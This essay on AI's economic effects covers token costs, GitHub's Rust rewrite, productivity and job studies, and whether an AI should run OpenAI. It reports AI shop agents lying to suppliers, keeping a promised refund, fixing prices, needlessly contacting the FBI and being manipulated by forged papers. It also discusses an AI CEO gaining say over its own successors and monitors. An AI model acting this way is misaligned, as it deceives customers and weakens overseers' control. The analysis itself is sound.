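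In June 2026 Altman said his own customers were complaining about cost, an issue that never came up at the start of the year. Companies were telling him, "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*. He called the line "kind of a meme", so we can't tell from it how many customers had really spent their budgets that quickly.

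The ride-hailing company Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget on coding assistants within four months and then capped each employee's use, according to Shaastra, a magazine published by the Indian university IIT Madras. Microsoft reportedly cut back its Claude Code licences because of the cost, according to Tom's Hardware. In the largest bill Tom's Hardware mentions, the team of OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger spent $1.3 million on OpenAI's tokens in one month. At that rate, a year's tokens would cost as much as 130 programmers paid $120,000 each.

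A company that exhausts its AI budget has planned badly, but the AI may still cost less than staff. If it budgets $100 a month per developer and spends $400, the year's budget will run out in three months. At that rate, it would spend $4,800 a year per developer, which is 4% of a $120,000 salary. In India, the same mistake matters much more, because $4,800 is 30% of a $16,000 salary.

Some of the spending was waste. Amazon employees admitted giving AI agents unnecessary tasks to keep their places on an internal ranking of AI use. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce AI tokens, also encouraged heavy use by saying that engineers should use tokens worth at least half their salary.

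### GitHub's $120,000 rewrite

The best-documented saving comes from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. In 2026 it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, switching from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the new version's more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

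GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Their time should count as a cost too.

GitHub's saving depends on how many people the old method would have needed. If it had needed five people at $60 an hour, a year or two of their work would have cost between $600,000 and $1.2 million. If all five instead worked full-time on the AI version for 14.5 weeks, their pay would come to $174,000. Tokens would add $120,000, for a total of $294,000, so GitHub would save at least half.

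At $8 an hour, the same team would cost between $80,000 and $160,000 by the old method and $143,000 by the new one. The new method could therefore cost an Indian employer more than the old one on a project where it saves an American employer a lot of money, although the Indian employer would still get the software much sooner.

Even the American saving may be hypothetical. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". If GitHub would never have paid a team to do it, the $120,000 was new spending and didn't reduce the wage bill. The resulting software ran three to six times faster in GitHub's own tests, and faster still when built directly into another program, which may well be worth the money.

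Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. In a similar case, the developers of Bun, Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript programs, moved it to Rust at an estimated AI cost of $165,000, according to Willison (2026). They already had a large set of automatic tests that didn't depend on the old programming language, so agents could check much of their own work. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, thought a small team would have needed a full year, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* GitHub and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and both estimates of what the work would have taken without AI come from the people who led the rewrites.

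Some costs may come later. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub merged the new code in 128 batches, which works out to more than 6,000 lines each. No human read all of it. If the automatic tests missed a fault, engineers will have to find it in code that nobody on the team wrote.

### Twice as many code changes

Most programming is everyday work rather than a single large rewrite. A study by He and colleagues examined this everyday work at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would use AI to double its engineers' output within a year. The measure was *pull requests*, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

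The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 30% after adopting AI while those coworkers' output rose by 10%, only the 20-point difference would be attributed to AI. By this method, the gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use, reaching 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically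 significant at the usual 5% level. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the true effect remains uncertain.

Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The token cost of one pull request went from roughly $1.60 to $19. That is still small compared with the programmer's pay. At a salary of $120,000 a year and the rate before the push of 21.2 pull requests a month, a developer's pay comes to $472 per pull request.

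The extra code also needed checking. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company handed much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

This hasn't caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure can miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually good place to use AI, with unlimited tokens and many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

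### From code to finished software

A company can't sell a pull request, which is only a proposed change to code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code they produced with AI reached users. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compares what the two did next.

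With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more *commits* (small batches of saved changes) and worked on 50% more projects. But they published only 30% more *releases*, the finished versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model. At each stage, software needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, such as reviewing a change or deciding what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not at all easily. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula for one stage is:

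output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are. To get past it, a company has to make the human stages faster or let AI take them over.

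The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. Their data also excludes software that companies write for their own use, where savings would be harder for outsiders to see.

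Whether AI saves money can depend on how output is measured. The next table shows a programmer's salary plus the $10,300 yearly Claude Code bill, divided by the gain in output.

| If AI raises output by | Cost per unit at a $120,000 salary | Cost per unit at a $16,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (releases, Demirer and colleagues) | 16% lower | 26% higher |
| 46% (pull requests, He and colleagues' cautious estimate) | 26% lower | 12% higher |
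| 109% (pull requests, the full increase) | 48% lower | 21% lower |

The American employer breaks even if output rises by 9%, while the Indian employer needs a 64% rise. If the AI bill really were triple the salary, as BusinessLine reported, output would have to quadruple to break even. The first row is a rough guide because the 30% figure and the AI bill come from different developers.

These are savings per unit of output. A company whose developers produce 46% more spends more in total than before unless it employs fewer of them, and it makes more money only if customers want what they produce.

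### Profits

Company accounts show less financial benefit from AI than the productivity studies would suggest. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. *Where AI costs are made or saved in software development* (McDaniel, 2026) cites IBM research in which 79% of executives saw productivity gains from AI but only 29% could measure the financial return with confidence. IBM sells a coding agent, so it had little reason to publish the second figure unless customers were already raising the problem.

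AI can save employees time without raising a company's profit. If AI lets an employee finish a report an hour early, the employer still pays for the hour. The company gains only if the employee does something useful with that hour, or if the company later manages with fewer people. Competition may also force the company to pass the gain to customers through lower prices. A survey of executives' impressions can't distinguish these cases from ones in which the tool saved nothing.

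### Would cheaper AI mean fewer jobs?

When a model does a task for less than a person charges, an employer has a reason to use the model. Economists call replacing the person *substitution*, and on its own it reduces demand for human work. But cheaper production also lowers prices, and customers may buy more.

Suppose a firm sells 100 programs a year and each takes ten hours of human work, or 1,000 hours in all. AI cuts that to five hours per program. If lower prices raise sales to 150 programs, the firm needs 750 hours and some people lose work. If sales rise to 250, it needs 1,250 hours and has to hire. Jobs grow only if sales more than double. There is no sign of such a rise in demand in the app marketplaces so far, but businesses that could never afford custom software may behave differently from people choosing phone apps.

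People could still have work even if AI were better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. David Ricardo used this idea in the early 19th century to explain why a country gains from trade even when its partner makes every product more efficiently. The gain depends on what each side gives up to do a task.

Take two tasks, fixing programs and answering customers' calls, where each fix and each call is worth $10:

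| One hour of | Fixes | Calls | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing | 12 | 6 | Fixes, worth $120 |
| A person's time | 1 | 3 | Calls, worth $30 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but an hour of its work brings in $120 on fixes and $60 on calls, so its owner will use it for fixes while computing is scarce. An employer who wanted to replace the person on the phones would need half an hour of computing to handle the same three calls. That costs $60 at $120 an hour, while the person can do the job for up to $30.

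The person's protection comes from the scarcity of computing. The most an employer will pay the person for an hour of calls is the cost of having the AI answer them:

highest wage = price of an hour of computing × (person's calls per hour ÷ AI's calls per hour)

The ratio here is 3 ÷ 6, or one half. If companies build so many data centres that an hour of computing costs $4, nobody will pay the person more than $2 an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering calls and can still find work, but can't live on the pay. If a person needs $8 an hour to barely live on, computing has to cost at least $16 an hour for the job to pay enough.

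Cheap computing would also lower the price of whatever AI produces, so $2 would buy more than it does today. Rent and food prices would fall less, because they depend on land and materials. The formula may not apply to some work at all, because customers want a person to do it or the law requires one.

The estimate by Demirer and colleagues suggests a better near-term outcome for workers. If output needs both code and human judgement and neither can easily replace the other, people who can judge code become more valuable as it gets cheaper to produce. That would help an experienced reviewer more than a beginner whose job was to write simple code.

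### Employment so far

Layoff announcements are poor evidence that companies have saved money by replacing staff with AI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, Altman said in March 2026 that almost every company making layoffs blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it has become more efficient. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs*, a report on India's IT industry from a Delhi research institute, also warns that gloomy predictions can fulfil themselves by making employers cautious about hiring.

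Payroll records are more reliable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses data through July 2025 from ADP, a large American payroll company. It compares workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, accounting for changes that affected a whole firm. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' tasks first, although other changes since 2022 could also have affected young applicants most.

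A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The two results don't necessarily conflict. An employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff, and an average over all workers can hide a loss among the youngest.

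Both studies cover a period before the agents of 2026, so they can't show whether today's tools replace people. The 2026 studies of programming measured output rather than jobs. At the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests tripled while the number per developer only doubled, so the number of people submitting them must have grown by about half. Some of those people were managers who had gone back to coding, and the study doesn't give total staff numbers. Still, the figures give no sign that the company met its target by shrinking its engineering team.

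### Altman on jobs

At the Forbes India briefing, Altman expected AI to take over part of some jobs and transform others. He sounded more worried on 11 March 2026, at BlackRock's summit in Washington. He said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this balance shifts if people in many jobs struggle "to outwork a GPU". He didn't think anyone knew what to do about it, and predicted that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment". Lichtenberg notes that Altman had said in December that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", because he believes people will eventually invent new roles.

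In the same talk, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to make AI "too cheap to meter". Comparative advantage would then do least for wages, since it protects people only while computing is expensive. Altman appears to have seen part of the problem, because he spoke of a "forever deflationary world" in which prices keep falling and society needs new ways to measure quality of life. But people whose work has lost its value would still need an income to benefit from falling prices.

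By August, Altman thought the change would come more slowly. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected the software business to be "up for grabs right away". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reported that he told the podcaster David Senra, "I was wrong about a few things", including speed, because "the economy just has so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He thought a slower transition had the advantage of being smoother.

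Altman gave himself as an example. He still clicks through his email, copies text between chat programs and works through a to-do list, although Codex could do much of this for him, according to a Chinese translation of the interview in Huxiu's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026). He blamed the products more than the users, and compared today's AI to smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together well.

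Some of the savings are missing because companies are slow to change their habits. Developers in the study by He and colleagues needed about nine months with the tools before their output doubled, so companies that started recently may yet see gains. But this delay doesn't explain why companies that have changed their habits still need people to review code, or why the additional apps haven't increased total use. Better models may do more of the reviewing, but they can't increase customers' demand for software.

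Altman revised only his timetable, not his March warning about labour and capital, and he told Senra he still expects upheaval at many software companies. A slower change would give workers more time to retrain and governments more time to respond, but it wouldn't raise the wage people could earn once computing became cheap.

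## Should an AI run OpenAI if it could do so better than Altman?

Altman has applied his predictions about AI and work to his own job. In October 2025 he said OpenAI ought to be the first big company with an AI chief executive, and in February 2026 he said he would never stand in the way of one. By July he was saying that people don't want an AI in charge of a company.

The case for an AI running OpenAI has to rest on better decisions, because the savings Altman promised Forbes India hardly matter here. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 listed his salary as about $76,000, while the company's revenue and losses imply that it spent about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A chief executive who used that money 0.1% better would be worth $21 million a quarter.

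### What Altman said

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman in front of a conference audience on 17 October 2025. Some later reports date the remarks to November because Cowen announced the recording that month, in Marginal Revolution's *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (2025).

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen asked how to reorganise an institution around a future model. Altman replied "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman said, "No, the whole thing." He said he found it useful to ask what would have to happen for an AI to do his job much better than he does, "which clearly will happen someday", and what stood in the way.

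Altman thought AIs would mostly run one substantial division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years", but he gave no year for an AI chief executive. When Cowen pointed out that chief executives have a growing public role, Altman offered to keep that part himself while the AI made the decisions. He expected society to take much longer to accept an AI running the company than AI would take to become good at it, because people trust other people more than AI, "even if they shouldn't".

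OpenAI was not close to letting an AI run it. In the same conversation, Altman said the company was "very far" from having AI agents sort out its office messages, because nobody there had made the effort. He also said OpenAI brings in human experts to understand the countries it deals with, and that he would be surprised if GPT-6 made them unnecessary.

Forbes published its profile *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026) online on 3 February and in its February/March print issue. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, Altman told the magazine that he ultimately wants to hand OpenAI to an AI system. He reasoned that if the goal is AI that can run companies, OpenAI should be no exception. "I would never stand in the way of that," he said, adding that he should be "the most willing" to do it. Agarwal called this a succession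 plan, but in the reported remarks Altman doesn't say when the handover would happen, how the successor would be tested or who would test it.

On 19 February, at the summit in New Delhi, Altman said that a superintelligence would at some point be able to do "a better job being the CEO of a major company than any executive", himself included, according to transcripts on Dailymotion and in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026). The headline of Angelo (2026), *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, added the word "soon". Altman had said that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, but he didn't say how long after that one would be fit to run a company.

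That spring, Altman still described a person in the chief executive's job. At BlackRock's summit in March, he predicted that chief executives, presidents and leading scientists would become unable to work without heavy help from AI, Lichtenberg reported. In April he said that a billion-dollar company with one human member and a workforce of AI agents already existed, according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026).

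In June he moved further from the October position. He and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in their plan, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They wanted AI that stays under human control and doesn't replace "human judgment about what matters". OpenAI had also softened a research goal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The previous autumn the company had aimed for an AI that could do research on its own by March 2028, but it now expected AI to do a significant fraction of the research alongside people.

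Altman reversed his position in July, on the podcast Invest Like the Best. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, which relays a Business Insider report, quotes him as saying that the world wants to know "the person that's going to be responsible" for a company's decisions, and that "they don't really want an AI CEO". He also said that people are very good at a kind of judgment that AIs "seem to really deeply struggle with".

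Altman already knew in October that people would prefer a human, but he treated that preference as a possibly irrational source of delay. By July he saw it as a reason to keep a person in charge. His view of the technology had changed too, since he had earlier thought that AI might be "pretty good pretty soon" at most of the actual decisions. But in July he was describing what people want, and he didn't say whether a better AI should run OpenAI if people came to accept one, so he never directly withdrew what he told Forbes.

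The Next Web suspected that Altman found it convenient to say humans are irreplaceable, because his products are blamed for job cuts. His earlier message also suited him, since handing OpenAI to an AI would be a strong advertisement for it. Altman has kept to the newer message. In his August interview with David Senra, he said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

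### The argument for an AI chief executive

The position Altman took in February amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. OpenAI aims to build AI that can run companies.
2. Such an AI would eventually run OpenAI better than Altman does.
3. Whoever would run a company better should run it.

If all three are true, an AI should eventually run OpenAI. Altman has asserted the first two. He hasn't stated the third in those words, but his remarks to Forbes depend on something close to it.

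One good argument for Altman's position is fairness. OpenAI sells systems that take over parts of other people's jobs. If Altman welcomed that for programmers but ruled it out for chief executives, he would be exempting himself from a rule he helps impose on everyone else. He is also badly placed to judge whether he should be replaced, so he has a reason to commit himself early, before a rival exists whose merits he might be tempted to dispute.

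Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, and a bad decision about safety could hurt many of them. If an AI would make fewer such mistakes, keeping Altman in the job for the sake of tradition would harm people. Directors could examine an AI in ways no executive would tolerate. They could give a thousand copies the same decision, change one fact at a time and see which facts altered the answer.

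Altman already delegates decisions to people who make them better than he does. He told Cowen that he used to spend a lot of time on product strategy, but a colleague who now handles it is "much better at it than me". He would say that handing the rest of the job to an AI is the same on a larger scale. The difference is that he can take product strategy back, and a board can dismiss both him and his colleague.

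### What happened when AIs ran shops

The best-known tests of the second premise involve very small businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose what to sell, set the prices, found suppliers online and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves.

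The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius didn't make the sale. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

In the second phase of their experiment, which they reported in December 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to keep Claudius disciplined. They also used newer models and better tools. The business began to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have happened despite Seymour's management. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents were Claude models, so Seymour was probably eager to please, as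 Claudius was. Simple procedures seem to have helped more, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal ran a version of the shop in their newsroom and attacked it. One forged papers to make it look as if the shop was a Delaware public benefit corporation, the same legal form as OpenAI, and the shop's board had suspended Seymour's powers. The agents accepted the suspension and made everything free. The shop finished more than $1,000 in the red. A human chief executive would probably have called a director to check whether the papers were real.

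Simulations allow longer and more repeatable tests. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of about $2,218 in cash and stock, while the one person who tried the task reached $844. But an agent with a good average can still have a month bad enough to ruin a company. Claude's worst run ended below the starting $500, and in another run it wrongly decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

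*Vending-Bench 2* scores a model by its bank balance after a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, more than any earlier model. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it did some things for which a real manager could be taken to court. It promised a customer a refund and kept the money, lied to suppliers, and, in a version of the test with competitors, agreed prices with them.

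Later in 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco. Luna picked the goods and hired the staff, but Andon Labs remained their legal employer. So even in an experiment designed to put an AI in charge, a company run by humans took legal responsibility for serious risks.

These models are now out of date, so the sums that Claudius got wrong in 2025 are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do. Running a shop is also a poor test of whether an AI could run OpenAI, which has to raise billions of dollars, negotiate with governments and decide which research to back.

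### What the newest models can do

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) is a more recent test, though of research rather than management. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

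The kinds of mistakes the models made matter more for an executive than their scores do. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A chief executive with that habit would reject good advice from staff, and perhaps no one above it would notice.

OpenAI's account of its own research also suggests that its agents still depend on people. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had run a record number of experiments per researcher in mid-August, and that agents had taken over much of the troubleshooting for several teams. But more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Researchers rarely handed over high-level planning, and people still decided whether to "scale, pause, or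 deploy" systems. OpenAI may keep those decisions with people by choice, so this doesn't prove that its models would make them badly.

The second premise is only that an AI will *eventually* do better, and nothing here refutes it. Average balances on Vending-Bench rose quickly, and models have improved a great deal since. But the evidence shows that no AI was ready to run OpenAI when Altman spoke to Cowen or Forbes, and it gives no good reason to think one is ready now.

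It would also be hard to tell whether an AI was better than Altman at running OpenAI. Suppose Altman makes the right call on 50% of the company's biggest decisions and an AI would make it on 60%. By the usual statistical standards, directors would need about 194 decisions to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take 19 years at ten decisions a year. They could test the AI on old decisions instead, but its training text may include how those turned out. And for many decisions, such as whether to delay a model, nobody learns what would have happened if the company had chosen differently.

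### Who decides what "better" means?

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best manager on record by the measure Andon Labs chose, partly because it cheated a customer. The stakes would be higher at OpenAI, and a good measure would also be hard to choose because people disagree about what the company is for. Investors want a return, users want good answers, and its stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

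A hypothetical plan to release a model three months early would add $1 billion to profit and raise the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 2%. The extra risk adds an expected loss equal to 1% of the accident's damage, so the plan is worth it only if the accident would do less than $100 billion of damage. An AI might estimate the probabilities far better than Altman could. But most of that damage might fall on people who don't own shares in OpenAI, and a forecast can't determine how much their losses should count against the investors' gain. Someone has to choose that, and the choice is an important part of the decision.

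An AI chief executive could help people understand the choice, perhaps by working out what each group would gain or lose, or it could make the choice itself. The June plan rules out the second role, since Altman and Pachocki describe "deciding what is worth doing" as a long-term role for people. If they are right, an AI could run much of OpenAI but couldn't set its goals, and setting goals is a large part of Altman's job.

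### Does skill confer authority?

Even if everyone agreed on the goals, the third premise would need more support. The best doctor in town may know which of my habits will kill me, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to decide what I eat. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund called the step from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

Joseph Raz took a more favourable view of expertise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that someone has legitimate authority over you if following their instructions would help you do what you already have reason to do better than if you decided for yourself. A hiker has reason to get home alive, so a mountain guide who knows the weather can have authority over the route. If OpenAI's staff want the company to succeed in its mission, and an AI knows best how to do that, Raz's test seems to support putting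 the AI in charge. But Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. A country might reasonably prefer to decide for itself how to live with AI, even if it makes mistakes, and many of OpenAI's choices affect how it will live with AI.

Estlund's objection is weaker for a company than for a country, because employees can resign, investors can sell, and nobody elected Altman. His authority comes from the board that appointed him, presumably in part for his skill. An AI's skill would also be a reason to appoint it. A more defensible third premise is therefore that a board should appoint whoever would run the company better, provided the board can judge the work, hold someone responsible for it and end the appointment.

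People outside the company have no part in that appointment. Altman has acknowledged this problem for human leaders. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that neither he nor "any other one person" should have total control over OpenAI or over artificial general intelligence, and that governments need to set the rules, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was asked if he trusts himself*. It would be strange to deny that control to every person and then grant it to a single AI. His New Delhi speech contains the same tension. He said a superintelligence would do his job better, and less than a minute later he warned that centralising AI in one company could lead to ruin and said that AI should "extend individual human will".

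### Who could remove it?

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back five days later, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Mollman (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* that Altman said the firing would help him "be better" when people blame him for lost jobs. The episode showed that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the company can't do without that person.

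A company could come to depend on an AI even more heavily. After five years of AI management, the people who might have taken over would have left or be out of practice, and only the AI might understand how the contracts and projects fit together. Directors would also get most of their information about its performance from systems it managed.

An AI boss would pose a further problem at OpenAI that it wouldn't at a shoe company, because OpenAI's chief executive oversees the training of new models and decides how much testing they get and when they are released. An AI in that job would have a say over its own next version, the models that might replace it and the tools people use to monitor it. Altman also has a conflict of interest about his successor, but he can't directly change how that person thinks. OpenAI has also published cases in which its own agents took actions nobody had authorised.

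The board could keep its ability to remove the AI by having another developer's model check the AI's work, keeping a human deputy who practises making the decisions, and giving control over training to someone else. Each safeguard costs money or slows decisions, and each takes away part of the chief executive's job. With all of them in place, the AI would be closer to a very capable adviser than to the chief executive Altman described to Cowen, who would run "the whole thing".

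### What the law allows

OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs who can run it. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law puts the business under the direction of a board and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. An AI therefore can't join the board or hold final legal authority over the company, however good its decisions are.

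The rules for officers, such as a chief executive, are less explicit. Section 142 leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws or a board resolution, and doesn't explicitly require an officer to be human. But its wording implies that a "person" holds each office. Delaware's general definition of a person covers individuals and organisations such as companies and partnerships, and an AI system is neither. The most natural reading is that an AI can't hold the office, although the legislature didn't write the section with AI in mind.

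An AI also couldn't take on a chief executive's legal duties. Delaware courts have held that officers owe the company the same duties of care and loyalty as directors, and a 2023 case against a former McDonald's executive confirmed that officers must watch for wrongdoing in their area. Shareholders can sue an officer who breaks these duties, but not a model, which has no money to pay damages. If OpenAI sold shares to the public, federal law would also require its chief executive to certify its financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one.

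So when Altman said in July that the world wants to know who is responsible, he was describing a legal requirement as well as a preference.

A board could come close to having an AI chief executive by giving a person the title and letting the AI make the decisions. Directors may delegate a great deal, and Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Whether an AI counts as such an expert is unsettled. Directors also can't delegate their own responsibility. A Delaware court held in *Caremark* (1996) that they must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning what happens in the company. A board that let an AI run everything without checking on it would risk a lawsuit.

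### What OpenAI would have to approve

OpenAI's structure also puts another layer of people above the company's directors. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, which is a *public benefit corporation*, a business whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group at the time of the restructuring, but it can appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

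The Group's board would make the appointment, and would probably have to rewrite the chief executive's duties to fit an AI. OpenAI's public description of the arrangement gives the Foundation no separate vote on the post, but the Foundation could replace directors who chose an AI against its wishes. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also order OpenAI to hold back a model, so an AI chief executive would have to obey the committee's human members on the decisions that matter most for safety. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and appointing an AI would surely be one.

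An AI would therefore need much more than Altman's willingness to step aside. He sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, and he could resign from them and from his job, but he couldn't hand any of those positions to a machine. The directors of a public benefit corporation would also have to be satisfied that the AI was better for the public as well as for shareholders, and they couldn't settle that by looking at a bank balance or a benchmark score.

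The most likely result is the one Altman outlined to Cowen, in which the AI makes the decisions and he stays on as the public face. The law would still require him to understand what the AI was doing well enough to answer for it, and to be free to refuse. If the AI made 200 decisions a day, he would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.
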